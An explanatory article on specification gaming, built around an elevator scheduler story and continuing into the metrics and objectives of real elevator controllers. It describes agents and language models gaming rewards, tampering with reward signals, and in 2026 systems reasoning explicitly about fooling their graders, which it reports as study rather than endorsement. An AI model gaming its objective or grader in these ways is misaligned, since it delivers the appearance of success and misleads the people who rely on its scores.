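# Specification gaming by optimisers: the elevator schedule that cut measured waiting time by never admitting passengers

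## Objectives, proxies and the optimisers that exploit them

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving what the people who wrote it wanted. It can arise in any optimiser, meaning any process that searches for behaviour with a better score, such as an evolutionary algorithm, a learning agent or an organisation working to a target. In one story, an elevator scheduler meant to cut average waiting time brings the average to zero by never letting anyone board. Researchers have recorded dozens of cases of specification gaming, most of them in simulated robots and video games. The one they cite most often is a boat in a racing game that circles for points and never finishes the race.

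### Scores and searches

An objective function is a formula that gives each possible behaviour or design a score. If x is a design and f(x) is its score, the optimiser's only task is to find an x that makes f(x) high, or low if the score measures something undesirable such as waiting time. The calculation does not include the reasons for wanting a good score.

Evolutionary search does this by repeatedly scoring candidates, keeping the best and varying them. Suppose an engineer wants a simulated creature that moves quickly. A program generates a hundred random bodies, runs each for ten seconds in a physics simulator and records its average speed. It discards the slowest eighty, makes several copies of each of the other twenty with small random changes (a longer limb, a stiffer joint) and scores the new batch. After a few hundred rounds, the creatures will usually be much faster than the first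 batch, without the engineer having had to work out what a fast creature looks like.

Reinforcement learning works on behaviour over time. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with a small grid on which an agent can move rocks and diamonds about. The state is the current position of everything on the grid. An action is a move. After each move the agent receives a reward, a number that depends on the state:

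R_t = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area)

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Because both the environment and the policy may be random, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. It does this by trial and error, taking actions more often when they tend to lead to high reward.

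A reader might miss that this formula favours speed, since it has no explicit term for it. The agent collects the reward at every step once the diamond is in place, so in a ten-step episode a diamond that arrives at step 4 adds 7 to the return, while one that arrives at step 8 adds only 3. Here that effect is harmless and probably welcome.

### Why designers settle for a proxy

The intended goal is what the designers want to happen. Usually they can measure only a proxy, a quantity that stands in for that goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives two reasons why proxies are often unavoidable. Some goals, such as keeping a suitably polite tone in conversation, are too hard to put into a formula. Others are easy to detect but achieved so rarely that a learner has nothing to learn from.

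NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is a case of the second kind. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily check for a win, but a beginner rewarded only for winning will in practice never earn any reward. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which also rises for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels, repeatedly killing monsters and making no progress towards the amulet.

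Current AI development relies on proxies of this sort throughout. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a proxy for working code. The general problem is called Goodhart's law, a term from economics that refers to a 1984 work by Charles Goodhart. It is usually summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

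### What the search leaves out

A proxy does more damage when the optimiser does not rule out solutions that the designer would consider silly. In a 2017 experiment, for example, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without the harder task of gripping, lifting and placing the block.

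A person with the same instruction would hardly consider flipping the block, because a person knows what stacking is. The learning algorithm had only the height to go by, and by that measure a flipped block is a success. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, points out that a fuller objective would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are obvious once somebody has seen the flipped block, but nobody had thought to write them down before. Other tasks have many more such conditions.

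In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell goes further and concludes that people can seldom specify objectives completely and correctly in the real world, so giving machines a fixed objective is a poor foundation for further progress. The Lego case alone does not establish that much, since two more conditions might well have been enough there. It does show that the designer's assumptions affect the search only if the formula, the simulator or the test includes them.

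Better optimisers make specification gaming worse. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, leaving the weaker one closer to what the designer intended. An objective that gave sensible results for years can fail when someone optimises it with a better search algorithm.

Ignorance explains less of the cheating by the newest systems. Large language models have learned from enough human writing to recognise a cheat, and Rogero reports that models in 2026 often reason explicitly about fooling the program that grades them, whereas earlier systems found their tricks more or less by accident. These models may have the relevant common sense, but a training score that takes no account of it can still reinforce cheating.

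### What counts as specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome." When the objective is a reward for a learning agent, this behaviour is more often called reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for what models learn to exploit during training and studies "specification gaming" in models already in use.

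Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Let J_true(π) be the expected return of a policy under the reward the designers really care about, and J_proxy(π) its expected return under the reward they wrote. The proxy is unhackable if a gain on the proxy can never come with a loss on the true reward:

if J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π), then J_true(π′) ≥ J_true(π), for every pair of policies π and π′.

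The Lego reward fails this condition. An arm that flips the block every time would earn more proxy reward than one that tries to stack it and succeeds half the time, even though the first arm never stacks anything. The condition is also strict, since a single bad pair among all possible policies is enough to violate it.

Three other kinds of failure look similar from outside.

Reward tampering means raising the score by interfering with the system that computes or records it. Everitt and Hutter distinguish it from gaming by whether the agent changed the process that produces the reward or exploited a mistake in it. In their grid world, an agent that rewrote the formula so that rocks counted as diamonds would be tampering. They also count interference with the human feedback that trains a reward function, and with the function's inputs, as when a robot glues a picture in front of its own camera.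 They use "reward hacking" for gaming and tampering together, and Krakovna and colleagues likewise treat tampering as one part of the wider problem. The distinction is still useful because improving the reward formula does not help much if the agent can edit it.

Some cases are borderline. In another experiment from 2017, human judges watched a simulated robot hand and decided whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the object. Krakovna and colleagues discuss this as a case of an agent exploiting a weakness in human feedback, but it also somewhat resembles the example of the picture in front of the camera.

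Gaming is easier to distinguish from an ordinary failure to learn when the visible reward and what the designer wanted are scored separately. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, each with a visible reward and some with a separate hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one puzzle, the short route runs through a hazard and a supervisor is sometimes present. GPT-5-mini took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, and averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score, where the best possible result on each is about 40. In another puzzle, about interruption, the weaker GPT-4.1-mini averaged −46.55 on the visible reward and −45.92 on the hidden score. The gap between GPT-5-mini's two scores is a mark of gaming, while GPT-4.1-mini simply played badly on both measures.

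A good hidden score can also mislead. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's hidden score on the interruption puzzle was very good, at 41.27, but Çağatan and Zhao found that the model had mistaken the tile that shuts it down for an object to collect and walked straight into it.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the objective is correct. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned that following the expert earned reward. When the researchers substituted an expert that used the wrong order, the agent competently followed it even as its reward turned negative. This differs from specification gaming, in which an agent scores highly while doing the wrong thing. Rewriting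 the reward would not obviously fix goal misgeneralisation, because the reward was already correct.

Krakovna also requires that the behaviour be clearly a hack, and not just a poor solution, before calling it specification gaming. An arm that drops the red block next to the blue one has done the job badly, whereas an arm that flips the block has found another way to earn the reward. A surprising solution isn't necessarily specification gaming either. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which shocked expert players and helped to win the game. The same sort of search produced Move 37 and the flipped block, but Move 37 served the designers' goal of winning. Krakovna and colleagues concede that such solutions lie on a spectrum and that they have no objective way to divide it, so someone who knows the intended goal has to make a judgement.

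### How the catalogue grew

For a long time, researchers shared these stories informally. By 2018 several people had started separate lists, including the writer Gwern Branwen and the researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan. Joel Lehman and colleagues had also gathered anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms from the people who ran them. In April 2018 Krakovna merged these collections into a master list of about 30 examples, with a form for anyone to submit more. She checked submissions against her definition and put the entries into a common format. By April 2020, when the DeepMind article appeared, the list had around 60 examples.

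A public copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, and the most recent source dates from 2021. The elevator scheduler is not on the list. Fourteen entries come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, and ten credit Branwen. The evidence behind the entries is uneven. Many cite a research paper, often with a video, but one rests on a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no rear bumper sensors, and another on a comment in an online forum.

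Krakovna has argued that the number of entries in the list of specification gaming examples matters more than any single entry. People shown one loophole tend to answer that the designer should just have closed it, but that answer is harder to defend when they are shown fifty. This is a fair argument about the variety of gaming, but the list can't be used to estimate how common gaming is, because people submit the runs that went wrong in an interesting way and nobody counts the rest.

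Newer collections have appeared alongside it. *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026), co-authored by Krakovna, presents 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new accounts from the scientists involved, and has a public repository that takes further submissions. It covers real discoveries such as Move 37 as well as gaming, and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail. Çağatan and Zhao direct readers to another curated list of reward hacking and specification gaming. For language models, much of the recent material first appears in reports from AI companies and outside evaluators, which Rogero collected in September 2026.

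## The elevator schedule that serves nobody

In the elevator story, someone asks an optimiser to schedule a building's elevators to minimise average waiting time, measured from a passenger's arrival at a landing to boarding a car. The optimiser finds a schedule with an average of exactly zero. Then somebody looks at the simulated building and sees that the elevators never let anyone in. The program averaged only over passengers who had boarded, and since there were none, it recorded a zero.

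This version of the story has no named building, programmer or year, but the setting is realistic. In *Elevator group control using distributed genetic algorithm*, Alander, Ylinen and Tyni (1995) used an evolutionary search to tune the controller of a group of elevators in a simulated office building, aiming to minimise average passenger waiting time. A project like theirs could produce the result in the story only if the code that computed the average contained a careless mistake and the search could try leaving the elevators idle. A search that only adjusts the settings of a working controller may be unable to do that.

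### Looking for a first-hand account

Nobody seems to have published a case of an elevator scheduler that cut measured waiting time by never admitting passengers. The only elevator entry in the archived copy of Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, is about the video game Elevator Action. A learning agent stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over, for a small reward each time. Gwern Branwen's list of similar cases also includes Elevator Action but no elevator scheduler. Perhaps somebody half-remembered the Elevator Action agent and made up the rest, but there is no evidence for that.

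*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 27 anecdotes from people who work with evolutionary algorithms, and none involves an elevator. Lehman and colleagues chose these from more than 90 submissions, so an elevator story could be among the ones they left out. Stuart Armstrong's short list, *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, doesn't include the story, and neither do the cases readers added in the comments. A handful of web and preprint searches didn't find it either.

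Student projects and programming games come closer to the elevator story. In *Developing elevator control systems using genetic algorithms*, the students Daniel Molin and Jonathan Murray tried to evolve an elevator controller in a simulator. In the abstract, they report a "failure to come up with a satisfying control system" and don't mention a perfect score. A controller that works badly is a much more ordinary result than one that gets a waiting time of zero by never admitting passengers.

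The nearest match comes from Elevator Saga, a browser game in which players write programs to move elevators. Elevator Saga's *Help and API documentation* gives the goal as transporting people efficiently. One player described passing the sixth challenge with a program that keeps elevators on the ground floor until they fill up, then takes those passengers where they want to go. According to the game's developer, about half the passengers appear on the ground floor, so the program never picks up the other half. The player, not an optimiser, devised this strategy deliberately and called it cheating.

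These gaps don't prove the story is false. Such anecdotes used to spread by word of mouth, which Lehman and colleagues describe as "prone to error and outright loss". A course project from the 1990s could easily have produced a motionless elevator and left no record. On present evidence, though, the story is a thought experiment that people may have retold as an event.

### The tank legend

Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces an older cautionary tale about AI that has the same problem. In the best-known version, the US Army trains a neural network to recognise photographs containing tanks. The network does perfectly on the researchers' pictures but no better than chance on new ones, because it has learned to recognise the weather. The photographer had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

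Branwen collected versions of the tank story published since 1992 and found that they disagree about almost everything. The work happens in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. The network tells the pictures apart by the clouds, the shadows, the time of day or the way a laboratory developed the film. No version leads back to a report by somebody who saw the network fail. The citations tend to stop at the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who told the story with Stuart Dreyfus in a 1992 article and called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year repeats the story almost word for word without calling it a legend.

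The tank story probably began as a question from an audience member. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, at which the speaker described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin suggested that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone confirmed this. Branwen connects the talk with a project on aerial photographs by Laveen Kanal and a colleague. Kanal remembered that the project worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. If Branwen is right, the people who could have answered the rumour were not free to publish their results. This reconstruction is partly guesswork, but it explains how repeated retelling could turn a question into a finding.

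The process can also be quick. Branwen describes researchers who in 2016 deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. They wanted to see whether people could spot the flaw with a new diagnostic tool. By mid-2017 a writer was presenting the flaw as an accident.

An unsourced story like this can't be used to estimate how often a failure happens or how much harm it does. Branwen argues against repeating the tank legend even as a useful fiction, partly because a researcher who builds a tool for finding such faults needs a real faulty system to test it on. The lack of a source doesn't make the failure impossible, though. The tank legend is probably false, but Branwen also quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose group had a very similar problem with a program trained to identify insects from photographs. Student workers had photographed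 the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles had formed on different days. The program learned to classify the photographs by the bubbles instead of the insects.

With the elevator story it matters less whether anyone saw it happen, because its mechanism is arithmetic. Anyone can work it through on paper.

### Dividing by the people who boarded

Suppose passenger i arrives at time a_i and boards at time b_i, and let S be the set of passengers who have boarded by the time measurement stops. If |S| is the number of people in that set, their average wait is

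W = (1/|S|) Σ (b_i − a_i), summed over the passengers in S.

If nobody boards, the sum and |S| are both zero, so the average is 0/0, which is undefined. If the program returns 0 in this case, serving nobody becomes an optimal schedule, because no wait can be shorter than zero.

The elevator simulation library elevator-core reports an average wait of zero when nobody has boarded. Its *Introduction* lists researchers who are trying out dispatch strategies among its intended users. The statistics code, in *metrics.rs*, adds a rider's wait to a running total only when the rider boards, then divides by the number of boardings, so the average keeps its starting value of zero until the first boarding. An example in the file has a fresh set of statistics print "0 delivered, avg wait 0.0t, 0% util", where t stands for ticks of the simulated clock. The maximum wait is also updated only when a rider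 boards, so it would be zero even if the building were full of riders who had never been able to board.

An elevator that never moves gets a perfect average waiting time. This is harmless on a screen that shows "0 delivered" beside the average, but it becomes a problem if a researcher gives an optimiser only the average.

Other programs have treated missing information as zero, with similar results. In a comment under *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, someone who worked with school timetabling software describes a user who wanted to keep students from walking between two buildings a kilometre apart. The user entered the distances between rooms but forgot the cafeteria. The program treated the cafeteria as zero distance from everywhere and produced a timetable with no transfers, because every student in the timetable changed buildings by way of the cafeteria. Lehman and colleagues report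 a related case, in which an evolved repair to a sorting program made it always return an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted.

If a programmer leaves 0/0 undefined, the result in most languages is a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether it is smaller or larger than something else comes out false. A search that keeps a new schedule only if its average is lower than the best so far will therefore reject the motionless elevator. But if the first schedule it tries serves nobody, the search never replaces it, because no later average counts as lower than "not a number".

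Handling 0/0 properly would still leave most of the loophole open. Suppose n people have boarded, with an average wait of W, and the scheduler decides not to serve one of them, whose wait was w. The new average is

(nW − w) / (n − 1),

which is lower than W whenever w is greater than W. Dropping anyone with a longer than average wait therefore improves the score. If nine people wait 10 seconds each and a tenth waits 110, the average is 20 seconds. Without the tenth person it is 10, and nobody else's service has changed.

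This makes the story more plausible than it first appears. An evolutionary search can reach a motionless elevator gradually. It can start from a decent schedule and stop serving the passenger with the longest wait, then the next longest, improving its score each time. The process ends with a schedule that serves only people who arrive at an open door. Their waits are all zero, so the average is a valid zero, with no division-by-zero error to alert anyone.

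### Ten passengers and four schedules

A small example shows how these schedules score on other measures. Ten people arrive at 30-second intervals, from t = 0 to t = 270 seconds, and measurement stops at t = 300 seconds. Schedule A is an ordinary working elevator. Schedule B is the one in the story, which never admits anyone. Schedule C serves only the people who arrive at 0, 90, 180 and 270 seconds, who find the door open. Schedule D lets everybody in and never lets them out (assume the car has room for ten). Journey time is the time from arriving at the landing to leaving the car at the destination.

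| Schedule | Mean wait of those who boarded | Total waiting time, including unfinished waits | Total journey time, including unfinished journeys | People delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: boards each person after 20 s, delivers each 10 s later | 20 s | 200 s | 300 s | 10 |
| B: never moves | 0 s (by convention) | 1,650 s | 1,650 s | 0 |
| C: boards four people at once, delivers each 10 s later, ignores the rest | 0 s | 990 s | 1,030 s | 4 |
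| D: boards each person after 20 s, delivers nobody | 20 s | 200 s | 1,650 s | 0 |

On the first measure, B and C tie for the best score, and A does no better than D. An optimiser given only that measure would have no reason to choose the only schedule anyone in the building would want.

The second measure includes people who are still waiting when measurement stops. Under B, the person who arrived at t = 0 has waited 300 seconds by then. This is only a minimum, because the wait will continue and may never end. Statisticians call this a censored wait. Medical trials have censored data too, because if a patient is alive at the end of the study, researchers know only that the survival time is longer than some figure. Leaving those patients out would remove the longest survivors and make the treatment look worse than it is. An elevator looks better when the people still on the landing are left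 out, because the longest waits are missing.

With the censored waits included, B's total is 300 + 270 + … + 30 = 1,650 seconds. C's total is 270 + 240 + 180 + 150 + 90 + 60 = 990 seconds, all from the six people it left waiting. Both are far worse than A. Dividing these totals by ten would not change the ranking, because all four schedules have the same ten arrivals, whereas the scheduler could change the divisor in the original average.

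Measuring for longer makes the difference clearer. If people kept arriving at the same rate and measurement stopped after 600 seconds, A's average over all arrivals would still be 20 seconds, while B's would rise from 165 to 315 seconds. A short test can fail to show that some passengers are being ignored, because if a car normally takes 20 seconds to reach people, anyone who arrives in the last 20 seconds of the test adds the same amount to the total waiting time whether or not a car is on its way.

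Counting censored waits doesn't expose the problem with D, because its passengers all board promptly. Total journey time does, at 1,650 seconds for D against 300 for A. B also scores 1,650, which seems fair, since ten people stuck in a car have got no further than ten people on a landing. C looks bad on this measure too.

The number of people delivered is enough to identify all three bad schedules, and it is the easiest of these figures to collect. It would make a poor objective by itself, because a schedule that kept all ten people waiting and let them out together at t = 299 would also deliver ten. The count works better as a check alongside one of the time measures.

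### Counting heads

Timing each passenger is awkward even in a simulator, because somebody has to decide what to do with the waits that never end. It is simpler to count the people on the landings at regular intervals. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects that count with waiting time:

L = λW

In the formula L = λW, L is the average number of people waiting, λ is the rate at which they arrive and W is their average wait. We can see why it holds by counting the people waiting every second and adding up the counts. Someone who waits 20 seconds appears in 20 counts, so the sum is the total waiting time in seconds. Dividing this total by the length of the measurement gives L, and dividing it by the number of arrivals gives W.

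In the example, λ is ten people in 300 seconds, or one every 30 seconds. Schedule A has an average wait of 20 seconds, so the law gives an average of 20/30, or about 0.67, people on the landings. Dividing the total wait by the length of the period gives the same result, 200/300. Schedule B has an average of 1,650/300, or 5.5, people waiting, and Schedule C has 3.3.

Little's law strictly applies to long-run averages, and B has none because its queue grows for as long as people keep arriving. The calculation still works over a fixed period if W includes the censored waits.

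Counting the people waiting prevents this because the count includes those who never board. Each person on the landing worsens the score every second until a car takes them. The scheduler can't improve the average by admitting fewer passengers, because the total is divided by elapsed time, which the scheduler can't change.

A building manager can also use the law to check a reported average. Multiplying C's reported average wait of zero by the arrival rate implies that the landings should be empty. But the manager would see three or four people standing there, so the reported average must be leaving some of them out. D would pass this check, but not if the manager also counted the people in the car, because D has 4.8 people riding on average, compared with 0.33 for A.

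*Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, includes an elevator task in which the wording of the goal has the loophole and the reward doesn't. The stated goal is to minimise the total waiting time of "all transported passengers". Read literally, an elevator that transports nobody does this perfectly. At each step, however, the agent's reward is

r_t = −(people waiting on all floors + people in the car) + a bonus when the car empties.

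The bonus is a positive number β for each passenger who was in the car. With one-second steps, the ten-passenger example would give A a total of −300 + 10β and C a total of −1,030 + 4β, while B and D would both get −1,650. A comes first for any positive β, and would even without the bonus. The formula in effect corrects the sentence above it. An objective based on that sentence alone could have rewarded a schedule that never admits passengers. Two simple learning algorithms trained on the *Gym4ReaL* task cut overall waiting time well below that of the fixed rules they were compared with.

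### What a head count still misses

A simulator generates its own passengers, so it always has an exact count of them, while a real elevator system usually detects only that somebody has pressed a button. *Submodular Function Maximization for Group Elevator Scheduling* (2017) measures each passenger's wait from when they press the call button, and points out that a scheduler can't calculate exact waiting times from what it can observe. If the queue count comes from the record of calls, a call that the system ignores and doesn't record adds nobody to the queue, and with every button disconnected the count would stay at zero.

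Milder versions of this problem can occur even when every button works. Twenty people waiting in a lobby usually press the button only once between them, the same as one person waiting on the ninth floor. Suppose the only car takes 10 seconds to reach whichever call it answers first and 40 seconds to reach the other. The average wait per call is 25 seconds in either order, so the two orders are equally good under an objective that counts calls. But the average wait per person is about 11 seconds if the car goes to the lobby first and about 39 seconds if it goes to the ninth floor first.

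When a full car stops at a landing, the call light goes out but nobody can get in, so the people waiting have to press the button again. If the record treats the second press as a new arrival, it omits the time they have already waited.

*Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) describes a learning agent with separate penalties for cases like these. The agent loses 0.01 points per time step for every passenger waiting on a floor or riding in a car, and 10 points when a full elevator stops to answer a call. One version also loses 100 points whenever it sends no elevator to a call, which equals the penalty for one passenger waiting 10,000 steps. These penalties show that the designers had thought about unanswered calls, but they aren't evidence that any agent had learned to leave calls unanswered.

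The last loophole is skipping a floor that hardly anyone uses. This would be much harder to notice than abandoning every floor except one, as the Elevator Saga player did. Counting the people waiting can even encourage it, because people who give up and take the stairs leave the queue.

Suppose one person an hour calls the elevator from the top floor and gives up after five minutes if it doesn't come. Never serving that floor adds 300 seconds an hour to the total waiting time, which by Little's law is an average of only 0.08 people on the landing. If answering the call takes 20 seconds and the detour makes ten people elsewhere each wait 40 seconds longer, serving the floor adds 20 + 400 = 420 seconds, so the schedule that never goes there has the lower total.

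The problem gets worse once people learn not to wait. After a few weeks, the regulars on the top floor will head straight for the stairs, the landing will be empty all day, and ignoring the floor will carry no penalty. A simulator with a fixed stream of arrivals would not show this change, but it can count the people who give up. elevator-core does, although it leaves their waits out of its average. In the top-floor example, any penalty above 120 seconds for each person who gives up would make serving the floor score better than ignoring it.

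## What working elevator controllers are told to minimise

Engineers who train elevator controllers avoid the loophole mainly by penalising the controller for every second that anybody waits, whether or not the wait ever ends. Some also remove the option of ignoring a call. The problem still occurs to a small extent, mostly in buildings where more people want to travel than the elevators can carry.

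### Squaring the wait

*Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a 1995 experiment that later researchers still cite. Crites and Barto trained a team of agents, one per car, to run four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building during the afternoon rush, when most people are heading down to the lobby. Passengers arrived at random, at a rate that changed every five minutes. Each car held 20 people and lost about 7 seconds whenever it stopped.

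*Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Crites and Barto, 1998) considers four quantities to minimise: the average wait, the average journey time, the share of passengers who wait more than 60 seconds, and the average squared wait. Crites and Barto chose the average squared wait because it keeps waits low and also encourages fair service. In their example, waits of 2 and 8 seconds have the same 5-second average as waits of 4 and 6 seconds, but their average square is 34 instead of 26.

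Squaring alone would not have stopped the scheduler in the story, because leaving out the longest waits lowers the average square too. The protection comes from the way Crites and Barto add up the cost. At every moment the simulator takes the squared wait so far of each person still waiting, and the agents try to minimise the total over time:

cost = ∫ e^(−βτ) Σ w_p(τ)² dτ, summed over everyone waiting at time τ.

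Here w_p(τ) is how long passenger p has been waiting at time τ, and the factor e^(−βτ) makes later waiting count for less. A passenger's wait counts even if they never board.

This running penalty weights long waits more heavily than the average squared wait does. Ignoring the discount, a penalty of w² per second adds up to w³/3 over a wait of w seconds. Waits of 2 and 8 seconds then total 173, while waits of 4 and 6 total 93, a much wider gap than between their average squares of 34 and 26. In the student project *Efficient Elevator Algorithm*, Toll, Barbour and colleagues (2020) planned two milder penalties. The first, one point per second for each waiting person, adds up to plain waiting time. The second, equal at each moment to the time waited so far, adds up to w²/2, and the students hoped it would teach the controller not to "abandon someone for hours".

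The discount rate, β, matters because it limits the penalty for abandoning a passenger. Crites and Barto set β to 0.01 per second. At that rate, someone who arrives now and never boards adds a penalty of 2/β³, or 2,000,000, while someone who boards after 20 seconds adds about 2,300. Abandoning one person is therefore as bad as making about 870 people wait 20 seconds each. With β at 0.1, it would be only about as bad as making three people wait that long, and a controller might well lower its total penalty by abandoning a passenger.

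### One decision per floor

Crites and Barto also restricted what the cars could do. Two rules matched what passengers expect: a car could not pass a floor where someone wanted to get out, and it could not turn round before answering all the buttons pressed inside it for its current direction. Three more rules built in basic knowledge of elevators: a car could not stop where nobody wanted to get on or off, could not pick people up at a floor where another car had already stopped, and went up rather than down when both were possible. These rules left each car with one real decision, whether to stop at the next floor or carry on past it.

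These rules exclude Schedule D in the ten-passenger example, which lets people in but never lets them out. They don't require a car to stop for someone on a landing, so an empty car could in principle pass every caller, but the running cost makes that a bad policy.

The agents trained on 60,000 hours of simulated operation, which took four days on a workstation of the time. With downward traffic only, they beat all eight conventional methods on all four measures. The table compares three of those methods with the team in which each agent had its own neural network.

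| Controller | Average wait | Average squared wait | Average journey time | Waited over 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector-based, similar to many real systems | 21.4 s | 674 | 47.7 s | 1.12% |
| Dynamic load balancing | 19.4 s | 658 | 53.2 s | 2.74% |
| Empty the System Algorithm | 15.1 s | 338 | 47.1 s | 0.25% |
| Reinforcement learning team | 14.7 s | 313 | 41.7 s | 0.07% |

The team beat the best conventional method by only 0.4 seconds of average wait, though that method used exact queue lengths, which a real elevator system would not have. Journey time fell by more than 5 seconds, even though the agents' objective left out time in the car. This is good evidence against gaming, since a policy that exploited a quirk of squared waits would be unlikely to improve the other measures too.

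How the conventional methods rank depends on the measure. Load balancing had a shorter average wait than the sector-based controller, but more than twice as many of its passengers waited over a minute, and their journeys took longer. When Crites and Barto added some upward traffic, the learning team in the table still had a shorter average wait than a rival method, but 1.40% of its passengers waited over a minute, against 0.50% for the rival.

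### Counting people by their button presses

A real controller detects only button presses, so Crites and Barto also tried replacing the exact penalty for waiting with one based on the presses alone. The first person's wait is the time since the press. The rate of later arrivals is estimated from the gap between the last car's visit and the next press. If that gap was 30 seconds, the formula adds one new person every 30 seconds. A call that is a minute old then counts as the person who pressed the button and about two others with shorter waits.

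In the 1998 version, everyone's wait ends when a car arrives, because the controller can't detect who boards. If a full car leaves ten people behind, they drop out of the cost until one of them presses the button again. The estimated arrival rate partly corrects for this, since a button pressed again after two seconds suggests a busy floor. But Crites and Barto capped the estimate at one arrival every 25 seconds so that very short gaps wouldn't produce enormous penalties. The ten people would therefore count as one person who has just arrived, followed by at most one more every 25 seconds.

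Using the button-based cost instead of the exact one did little harm in tests. The 1998 paper reports an average wait of 15.3 seconds with the button-based cost and 15.2 seconds with the exact cost, while the 1995 paper reports slightly better results with the button-based cost. Designers can often use the exact cost anyway, because the agent needs it only during training, when the simulator can calculate it from complete records. The finished controller can still run in a building that detects waiting passengers only through button presses.

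### Giving every call to a car

Commercial controllers have often used simpler proxies. *Decision-Theoretic Group Elevator Scheduling* (Nikovski and Brand, 2003) describes one from the Otis Elevator Company called remaining response time, the time a car would need to reach a new call. It tracks the wait of the people who made that call fairly well, but it leaves out the delay to people whose calls the car has already taken on, so a controller could serve each newcomer promptly by delaying everyone before them.

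Nikovski and Brand's scheduler, developed at Mitsubishi Electric, must assign every new call to a car. It picks the car that adds least to the expected remaining wait of everybody now waiting. The number of people waiting is fixed at the moment of decision, so the scheduler can't lower their average wait by changing how many people are counted. In tests on 20,000 combinations of building and traffic, it cut waiting times by an average of 20% compared with a conventional algorithm. The basic version assumes that the number of people on each floor is known and that cars never fill up, so it doesn't account for passengers left behind by a full car.

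Nathan Vaartjes and Vincent François-Lavet also had their controller assign calls to cars, in *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*. They simulated the six elevators and fifteen floors of a university building in Amsterdam, using button presses recorded there in June 2023. The recordings did not show how many people stood behind each press, so they drew the group sizes from a probability distribution. The agent received these rewards:

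| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each passenger waiting or riding, every 0.1 s | −0.01 |
| Each moving elevator, every 0.1 s | −0.01 |
| A passenger boards | +2 |
| A passenger gets out at the destination | +2 |
| A full elevator stops for a call | −10 |
| The agent sends no elevator to a call | −100 |

The agent loses 0.1 points per second for each passenger, so a trip that takes 40 seconds, including the wait, cancels the 4 points for completing it. Leaving aside the penalty for moving the elevator, a one-minute trip loses 2 points overall. If a passenger is left on the landing for five minutes, the agent loses 30 points and the penalty keeps growing. The rewards for boarding and arriving give the agent earlier feedback, but even without them it would lose many points by ignoring passengers.

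As in the 1995 experiment, later penalties count for less. The agent multiplies future rewards by 0.95 for each new call, and calls in the training data came about 33 seconds apart on average. At that rate, a passenger whom no elevator ever collects adds about 66 points of penalty in total. The penalty of 100 for sending no elevator more than doubles that total.

Vaartjes and François-Lavet tested two designs. The Branching agent decides independently for each of the six elevators whether to send it, so it can send none, and some calls did get no elevator. The Combinatorial agent chooses from 41 combinations of one, two or three elevators, so it always sends at least one.

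When the Branching agent sent no elevator, it behaved much like the controller in the story, but it was failing at its objective. It lost 100 points each time, and its total reward was well below the Combinatorial agent's, whereas gaming would have raised its score. The designers had set a suitable penalty, but the agent had not learned to coordinate its six decisions well enough to avoid it. Toll and colleagues saw a similar failure in a 20-floor simulation, where the score collapsed when their agent chose only one direction of travel.

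Both Amsterdam agents still beat the baseline by about 2 seconds per passenger, or 10%. The baseline was a rule-based method, still used in many ThyssenKrupp elevators, that adds the new passenger's estimated time to destination to the delay for everyone else. The agents used more energy because they often sent more than one elevator to a call. Their reward allowed this because it penalised a moving elevator no more per second than one waiting person.

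### When the queue is full

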